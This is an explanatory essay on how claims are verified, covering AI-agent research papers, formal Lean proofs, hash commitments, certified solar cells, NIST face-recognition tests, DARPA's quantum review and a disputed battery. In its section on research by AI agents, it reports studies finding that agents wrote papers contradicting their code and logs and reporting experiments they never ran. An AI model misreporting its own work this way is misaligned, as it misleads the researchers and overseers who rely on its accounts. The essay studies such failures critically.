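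Rerunning Sakana's kernels with Sakana's own checker would have repeated its mistake, so a replication should use different measuring tools where it can. In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how their system designed RNA molecules to fold into 60 target shapes. The program the system had used to improve its designs predicted that 43 would fold correctly. When the team required three prediction programs to agree, only one design passed. Even these three programs share some assumptions about RNA, and only a laboratory test could show how the molecules really fold.

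### What published tests leave out

A replicator needs to know what the original team tested, and most papers on language models don't give enough detail. For *Frontier Lag* (first released in May 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 publication records from 2022 to early 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a language model to extract the details and checked samples of its output against human coders.

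They compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of its tests, using an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart in 2025. The median gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but these papers may also be more careful in other ways.

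The missing settings matter more for replication. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which can change their scores a great deal. Only 21.2 percent of full texts on such models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Just 36 of the 3,052 papers disclosed every relevant setting. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

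Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference. Old models therefore seem to be a problem throughout this literature, not just in sceptical papers.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten safety papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external adversarial testing of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Only one person coded the papers, and the measure misses replications published after the papers were.

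### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers, so their results need checking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The agents never saw the papers, so they made a fresh attempt at each question rather than a strict replication. Researchers who wrote the original papers, the people most qualified to check the results, then graded them as conference reviewers.

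They scored one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1, a "strong reject". The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and answered criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed many of the same weaknesses.

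The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this and published the reviews. Anonymous reviewing can also be unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, given the low scores and specific criticisms, but two questions are too few to show how often agents fail.

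Carnegie Mellon University and several partners, including US national laboratories, released a larger study in October. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and to list what a good follow-up must contain. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to every paper. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared all 135 follow-ups with the code and logs behind them.

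None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these defects.

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed one criterion. But even if each paper could miss a tenth of the criteria, 104 of the 135 would still fail. A more serious worry is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best result, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. The judge was also not perfectly consistent, reaching the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 86.5 percent of a sample of 52 papers.

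Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used the released files to check the verdicts. They had a judge from another company regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the agents' makers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If that held for all 135, about 42 would pass instead of 21, so most would still fail.

They also traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, so outright invention was less common than misattribution. Automatically searching the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed figures.

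Claude Opus 4.8 failed the Carnegie Mellon integrity check on all 15 of its papers, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had misrepresented its experiments. The two studies looked for different things, since a paper that describes its code inaccurately fails the Carnegie Mellon check even if nobody meant to mislead. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or distorted results before they reached the final draft.

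### When a failed replication means little

Testing only an older model can also be misleading. Opus 4.8 produced no trustworthy papers in 15 attempts, while the newer GPT-6 Astra passed 11 times on the same problems.

How much a failed replication should lower your belief in a claimed ability depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that failure if the ability is real divided by the chance if it isn't. Suppose you start at 50 percent, and a tester tries an older model with a short prompt and no tools. This attempt might fail 70 percent of the time even if the ability is real, and it will almost certainly fail if it isn't. The ratio is about 0.7, so a failure should lower your belief only to about 41 percent. Now suppose the tester uses the claimed model with the developer's own settings, and this attempt would fail 5 percent of the time if the ability is real and 95 percent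 if it isn't. A failure should then lower your belief from 50 to 5 percent.

Small handicaps in a test add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine weaknesses, such as a cheaper model or a missing tool, cuts performance to 90 percent of what it would otherwise be, together they cut it to 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. This assumes the nine effects are independent, which real ones are not, but the weaknesses would still lower performance when combined.

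A developer can answer every failed replication by saying that the tester used the wrong prompt, just as cold fusion's advocates blamed the palladium. Testers can counter this excuse as Weber's critics did, by showing that their equipment works on a known signal. For AI, a tester can first reproduce an undisputed score with the same model and software, then try the disputed task. The developer can publish the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and cost. If an outsider uses the published setup and fails repeatedly, the developer has to explain what was missing from it. Some AI results, such as proofs that a computer can check, can be verified without rerunning the model that found them.

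## Results that anyone can check

Some results come with a certificate, an output that lets anyone confirm them cheaply without repeating the work that produced them. The factors of a large number are the simplest example. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. In October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole went to the board at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and, reportedly without a word, worked out this product by hand:

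193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The number on the right is 2⁶⁷ − 1. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but anyone in the room could check them in a few minutes.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives a modern example. Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. A claim that no such group exists is harder to support, because no list of names could confirm it.

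A certificate is very strong evidence because wrong factors never give the right product, so even the most sceptical reader should accept the factors. Multiplying them doesn't show how Cole found them, though, and the people who claimed quantum factoring "records" exploited that gap.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI model helped produce a certificate for a famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture is about maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches a small volume around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that it can then be undone everywhere, so that no two points land in the same place.

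On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his casual post on X. The map turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A full check also requires confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere. This takes longer by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides short Mathematica code for it.

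*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample using the proof-checking program Isabelle. The entry is dated the day the counterexample was announced, and other people posted checks in Lean, another such program, the same day. By contrast, laboratories took almost four weeks to settle whether LK-99 was a superconductor, even though it was cheap to make.

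The mathematician Terence Tao called the check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Its determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The certificate did not show why the terms cancel, so Tao wrote the post to work out a geometric reason. The conjecture remains open for maps of two variables.

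### Proofs that a computer checks

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single example can establish them. They need a proof, and experts can take months to check a long one. A computer can check the proof instead if someone writes it in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

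With Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, someone first writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition. A person or an AI model then writes the proof in the same language. A small trusted program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The kernel works only with the formal text, so a person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the claim in the headline.

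AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 work-years of human effort. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, so not everyone can check it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of computer memory when he tried, and finished only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

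Buzzard tells that story in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which also shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", but those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean would at least reject any proof of it. The more dangerous mistake is a statement that is too easy to prove. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of an empty claim.

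A formal proof can also cover less than a paper's headline claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of the 290 results that have code, or about one in eight. A reader therefore can't assume that Lean has confirmed a paper's main result just because the paper comes with Lean code. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

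Some formal statements are hard even for experts to confirm. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

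Another objection, from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, is that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. This is a good reason not to trust a paper's argument just because Lean code accompanies it. But if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the written proof contains a mistake.

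Lean's kernel can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the cause on 28 July.

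Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). De Moura, the creator of Lean, replied that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Kumar had used a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, contained a copy of the relevant part of Lean's kernel, including the bug. Two checkers are therefore better than one only if they are up to date and don't share code.

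*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional proof checkers that Lean began to include in October. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. A user can run all the checkers with one command. The remaining danger is mostly that a theorem is stated incorrectly, which no number of checkers will catch.

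### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 shows how several checks can support each other. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Anyone can check a correct setting against the list, but finding one may mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

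No single solved puzzle could refute this. A refutation needs a method together with a proof that it is fast enough on every large input. OpenAI announced one on 26 October, with a method whose running time is roughly

2^(K × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)), where K is a constant

As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn whatever c is, which makes the hypothesis false.

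OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of its claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended result, so Stefan Szeider of TU Wien compared the two in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the statement was correct and that the weaker bound was still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic also published a refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound.

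The simpler proofs helped because specialists could follow them without trusting Lean or reading OpenAI's code. An error in Lean's kernel would not also have made a short argument on paper convincing. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the blog post, had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

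Lean confirmed a statement about what happens as n grows without limit, which does not show that computers can solve hard puzzles faster. Szeider calculated that the method is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the method will never speed up a real calculation. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

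### Proving that you had it first

Sometimes a person has a result but can't publish it yet. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a string of 37 jumbled letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence saying he had seen Saturn as three bodies. If anyone else had announced the discovery first, he could have unscrambled the letters to prove he already knew. Robert Hooke did the same in 1676 with "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that it stood for "ut tensio, sic vis", meaning that the force of a spring is proportional to its extension.

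Anagrams are weak commitments because the same letters can make several sentences. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram into a message that Mars had two moons. Modern commitments use a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 64-character fingerprint.

1. Write the file and add a long random number to it.
2. Compute the fingerprint and publish it somewhere that records the date and doesn't let you change it.
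3. When it is safe, publish the file with the random number.
4. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

Changing a single comma in a file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. Without the random number, anyone could work out whether a file contained "yes" or "no" by computing the fingerprints of both.

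Security researchers use this method for software flaws that the maker hasn't fixed. A company whose model has found such a flaw, or a cryptographic attack too dangerous to publish, can commit to the details and reveal them once users are safe. Until then, outsiders know only that some file exists, not whether it describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or nothing at all.

Even after the reveal, a commitment proves only that the file existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the contents are true. Galileo was wrong about Saturn, since the two companions he saw were its rings. It also doesn't prove who wrote the file, or that it was the only one. Someone who wants to appear able to predict the future can make 1,024 files that cover every possible outcome of ten yes-or-no questions, publish all the fingerprints in different places, and later reveal only the file that turned out to be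 right. The remedy is to publish every fingerprint in one list and reveal every file.

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians, including a Fields Medal winner, used a commitment to test AI. In their experiment, called First Proof, they posed ten problems from their own unpublished research. They uploaded their solutions in encrypted form, set to open just before midnight on 13 February, according to Scientific American. Because the answers were locked, no model could copy them, and the organisers couldn't change them afterwards to suit the results. One of the organisers, Daniel Spielman, complained that nearly all papers about using language models came from the companies that make them.

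OpenAI posted its model's attempts at midnight Pacific time, about when the solutions were due to open. A fingerprint published the day before would have proved that the attempts came before the solutions, which the time of the post can't do. After hearing from experts, the company believed that at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. It couldn't be more definite because the proofs were in ordinary prose, which only specialists could judge. Scientific American points out that originality is even harder to judge than correctness, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's remark that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." The first round also had no rules about how much people could help the models.

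### The Erdős episode

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. According to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

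A proof checker would not have prevented this mistake, because the proofs were presumably correct and the claim was false only about who had found them. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had merely copied answers from the internet. That description understates the model's work, since finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is useful. It also proved a poor guide to later results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems. The results, which this time came with Lean proofs, settled three problems on Bloom's list.

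### Which records would fill the gaps

Checking a result can show that it is correct. A claim about what a system can do also needs separate documentation of which system produced the result, how much people helped, how reliably the system produces such results, and how much it cost.

| What the result leaves open | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| How many attempts failed | A list of problems fixed before the work begins, with every outcome |
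| How much people helped | Every prompt and the full transcripts, including abandoned runs |
| What it cost | Usage logs that cover the failures too |
| Whether the answer was already in print | A search by specialists, and a log of what the model looked up |
| Whose idea it was | Dated drafts or fingerprints from everyone involved |

In its August announcement, OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 for each of the ten problems, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not disclose how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that there were some. The failures don't weaken the ten proofs, but they raise the cost per solution. At $2,000 an attempt, if one attempt in ten succeeded, each solution would cost $20,000. For the October release, Fortnow (2026) reports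 in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it received.

Disputes about where a result came from are the hardest to settle. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, rumours spread that it drew on work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied using their prompt or proofs. He acknowledged that the method was similar, and the date he gave for OpenAI's work is later than when Buckmaster says news of the pair's result had reached the company. The proof would be equally correct either way. A fingerprint could show when each side had its proof, but only OpenAI's prompts and internal messages could show whether its staff had passed anything on.

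A benchmark can require most of these records in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to work without human help and answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. This result measures the model better than any list of successes, because it also counts the failures. However, it doesn't show what the model could do with a larger budget, such as $3,000 per problem.

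### Tasks without a certificate

Many of the tasks that people want AI to do produce no proof that anyone can easily check. If a model finds a flaw in a program, it can supply an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run that input to confirm the flaw. But if it reports no flaws, it can't supply similar evidence unless someone has formally defined what the program should do and proved that it does so. Tests provide only a partial check, because they can miss errors or, as with SWE-bench Verified, reject good work.

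Checking a summary, a translation or a diagnosis requires someone with the skill to judge it, who may have to redo much of the work. A forecast can be checked only after the event, and one correct forecast may be luck.

Claims about reliability and safety have no certificate either, because they cover everything a system might do. We can't prove that a robot will fold 95 of the next 100 shirts by watching it fold one, or that a chatbot will never give a dangerous answer by collecting a thousand harmless ones.

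## Independent test laboratories and staged review

Few products come with a proof that buyers can check, so someone has to measure their performance. Because makers have an incentive to favor their own products, specialists in some fields don't count a result until an outside laboratory has obtained it.

### Certified solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of the light's power that it turns into electricity:

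efficiency = maximum electrical power ÷ (light intensity × cell area)

Researchers can make honest mistakes with every part of this formula. New types of cell are often only a few millimetres wide, and light that lands just outside the edge can still reach them. Suppose a cell 3 millimetres square also collects light from a rim 0.3 millimetres wide around it. It then collects light from 12.96 square millimetres instead of 9, so a cell with an efficiency of 20 percent could appear to reach 28.8 percent. Laboratories prevent this by covering the cell with a mask with a hole of known size.

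The light source causes another error. Researchers set the test lamp's brightness with a reference cell, usually made of silicon. If the lamp is too strong in the colours that the new cell absorbs best, the new cell gets more usable light than the reference cell indicates. If this raises the new cell's current by 5 percent more than the reference cell's, the new cell looks about 5 percent better than it is.

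A solar cell's output can also drift. In cells made of perovskites, a family of crystals, charged atoms move when the voltage changes. A quick sweep from high voltage to low therefore often gives a better figure than a sweep from low to high, and neither may match what the cell delivers after a few minutes.

Michael Saliba and colleagues estimated the size of such errors in 2023, using a database drawn from about 16,000 papers on perovskite cells. They compared the current measured under a lamp with the current calculated from each cell's response to separate colours. The two should agree, but the lamp figure was 4 percent higher on average. Some of the gap may come from the physics of perovskites. If it were all error, a cell that is 25 percent efficient would be reported as 26 percent efficient, and new records often beat old ones by less than one percentage point.

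In 2017 Ricky Dunbar and colleagues had ten laboratories, two of them accredited, measure the same solar cells. The results for a slow-responding perovskite cell varied almost ten times as much as those for an ordinary silicon cell. The laboratories' choice of method affected the results far more than their equipment did.

Martin Green of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues have published tables of record solar cell efficiencies since 1993. They accept only results from recognised test centres, such as Fraunhofer ISE in Germany and AIST in Japan. They specify how to define a cell's area, and the main table for ordinary cells requires at least one square centimetre. When the centres test perovskite cells, they now hold the voltage at each step until the current settles.

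The company usually pays for the measurement, as in many other industries. This does little harm because the company doesn't choose the method. However, the company selects the cell to be tested, so a certificate may be for the best of hundreds. The certificate also doesn't show how long the cell will last or what it will cost to make.

### Face recognition at NIST

The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software on its own computers. Developers submit a finished program, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen, including police mugshots and visa pictures. Testing is free, and developers agree in advance that NIST will publish the results under their names. In the continuing test of one-to-one matching, they can submit a new version only every few months, which limits how much they can learn about the hidden images by trial and error.

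The agency has exposed faults, but it has also confirmed progress. In 2018 it searched a collection of 26.6 million photographs and found that the best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014.

A year later NIST published results for 189 programs, broken down by race, age and sex. When comparing two photographs, many programs wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The gap varied widely between programs. A vendor's overall accuracy figure would not have shown these differences.

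NIST's tests of face recognition software don't cover how customers use it. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image from a shop's camera. A good score on posed portraits is little help in predicting how well a program will handle such images, or what officers will do with a match. NIST also can't be sure that a vendor sells the same program it submitted.

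### Reviewing a machine that does not exist yet

Several companies say they will have a useful quantum computer within a few years. Investors and governments have to decide now whether to believe them, before there is a machine for a laboratory to test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033, which means that the machine's computing is worth more than it costs.

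DARPA's initiative has three stages. Reviewers first examine the concept, then the plan for developing it, and finally whether the machine can be built as designed and work as intended. Each stage costs more than the last, so the agency can drop an implausible design before spending much on it.

| Stage | What the reviewers examine | Usual length | Largest award | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
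| A | The concept | 6 months | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | The research and development plan | 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Whether the design can be built and will work | Varies | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

DARPA lists only companies with a current contract, so a missing company may simply be between stages.

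*The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025) describes a review team of more than 293 experts from 11 organisations, in addition to DARPA's own staff. In Stage A, they grade a concept on 50 points, such as how the parts fit together and what could go wrong in the supply chain. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025) explains that all reviewers sign conflict-of-interest and confidentiality agreements, and that an organisation paid to check the designs may be barred from entering its own.

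Even so, a company can enter Stage C without a working machine. When Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered it in October 2026, Stoutimore, who manages the initiative, said that this is where "we begin moving from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). PsiQuantum had won a $125 million award for Stage C in July. *PsiQuantum's $125 Million DARPA Deal Buys Verification* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the money pays for tests of components, manufacturing and cooling systems. PsiQuantum had not yet publicly shown a single logical qubit, a qubit protected from errors by combining several physical ones.

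The order in which companies advanced is also a poor guide to the quality of their hardware. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the last stage early because they came from an older DARPA programme for approaches few others were studying. Ivezic's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* (2026) recounts that the older programme dropped Atom Computing, which had already announced a 1,180-qubit array, and kept Microsoft, which had not convinced physicists that it had even one qubit. Atom Computing re-entered at Stage A and has now caught up.

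### The dispute over Microsoft's qubit

Even small disturbances can destroy the information in an ordinary qubit. Microsoft is trying to build a topological qubit, which would spread the information between the two ends of a very thin wire so that a disturbance at one end could not destroy it. The design requires Majorana zero modes, unusual states that theorists expect to find at the ends of certain superconducting wires.

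In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip with eight topological qubits. The paper it published in *Nature* at the same time reported a narrower result, a way to measure whether a wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. The journal's editors added a note that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes, according to Ivezic's *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (2026).

The physicist Henry Legg then re-examined the data in *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs-Al hybrid devices"* (2025). The parity measurement makes sense only if the wire has a superconducting gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't occupy. Microsoft had used an automatic procedure to find parts of the device with a gap. Legg showed that the procedure could classify the same region as having a gap or not, depending on choices such as the range of magnetic fields. He also examined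 measurements of how well the wire conducted, which Microsoft had archived publicly but left out of the paper, and concluded that there was no clear gap.

*Nature* published a version of Legg's critique in June 2026, with a reply from Microsoft. The University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026) adds that Legg, who works there, had found coding errors that hid other regions of interest. Microsoft admitted one error but calculated that it changed the estimated gap very little and that the region Microsoft had used was still classified as gapped. Its main defence was that its staff had used the procedure only to help tune the device. It argued that the evidence was an electrical signal that switched between two values and varied with the magnetic field, and that this signal would have washed out without a gap.

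The coding error therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether something more ordinary than a Majorana zero mode could produce that signal. Some independent physicists have called the later results promising but still doubt that the device is a qubit. Ivezic, a consultant who admits he has long distrusted the Majorana claims, lists what would persuade him, including a peer-reviewed demonstration of control over the qubit and replication by a team unconnected with Microsoft.

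A qubit has to work along two axes, usually called Z and X. In *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, Microsoft Quantum (2026) reported a Z measurement in which the parity of one wire in a newer device typically lasted about 20 seconds. In an earlier device, the lifetime measured along X was only about 10 millionths of a second.

Even that X figure may overstate how long the qubit keeps its information. Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma (2026), in *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron*, calculated that connecting the measuring equipment can stabilise the state. In their model, the state lasts for microseconds during a measurement even if the isolated qubit would keep its information for only tens of nanoseconds. The result is theoretical and depends on how much electrical noise the device has, but it means that a long lifetime during measurement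 can't be taken as the lifetime of an idle qubit.

Microsoft has cited DARPA's review in its defence. Chetan Nayak, Microsoft's head of quantum hardware, says in Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* that DARPA moved the company to the final phase after evaluating its public and private results. This is some evidence for Microsoft, since DARPA's experts have seen data that Legg has not. But DARPA might well advance a design that would be valuable if the physics worked, in order to find out whether it does. DARPA promises to share its findings with the rest of the US government, but the public sees little more than which companies have advanced.

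A similar review could help assess predictions about AI, such as a company's promise that its next system will run a whole research project unaided. Reviewers could ask what the system would do, what it would cost, and which intermediate results would show that the plan was failing. But an AI developer may finish and replace a model in less time than Stages A and B take together.

### Donut Lab's battery

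At the CES trade show in January 2026, the Finnish company Donut Lab announced a battery that it said was ready for production. The company said the battery could store 400 watt-hours per kilogram, charge in five minutes and last 100,000 cycles. It also said the battery was solid-state, meaning that it has a solid material between its electrodes instead of the usual liquid.

Donut Lab hired VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, to test its solid-state battery. By late March VTT had produced five reports. Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery* (2026) pointed out that none of them covered the battery's energy density or how many charge cycles it lasts, although anyone can find the energy density by weighing a cell and measuring how much electricity it delivers.

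In June the YouTube channel Ziroth published an investigation alleging that the cells were ordinary lithium-ion ones. Electrek (2026) also reported a complaint by a former executive of Nordic Nano, a partner company, that the battery had never met its specifications. newmobility.news' *Finnish fraud* (2026) called the battery a scam and wrote that the Finnish authorities were reportedly looking into it.

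VTT then measured the cell's energy density at 409.3 watt-hours per kilogram, slightly more than Donut Lab had promised (Hentunen, 2026, *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*). The number is credible because VTT used its own scales and battery tester. It shows that 400 watt-hours per kilogram was not impossible for the company, at least in one cell.

VTT tested only one cell, though, and Donut Lab supplied both the cell and the test plan. According to Donut Lab's *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery*, the cell had the same chemistry as the earlier ones but was optimised for energy. VTT charged and discharged it at a rate that takes about ten hours. Charging in five minutes needs a current about 120 times as high, and batteries built for high energy often cope badly with high currents. VTT has therefore not shown that a single cell can combine the high energy density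 with five-minute charging.

| Claim | What outside laboratories have measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 400 watt-hours per kilogram | 409.3, in one cell | Whether cells from a production line match it |
| Five-minute charging | VTT confirmed fast charging in an earlier version | Whether the high-energy cell can do it |
| 100,000 cycles | Nothing close to this number | Almost everything |
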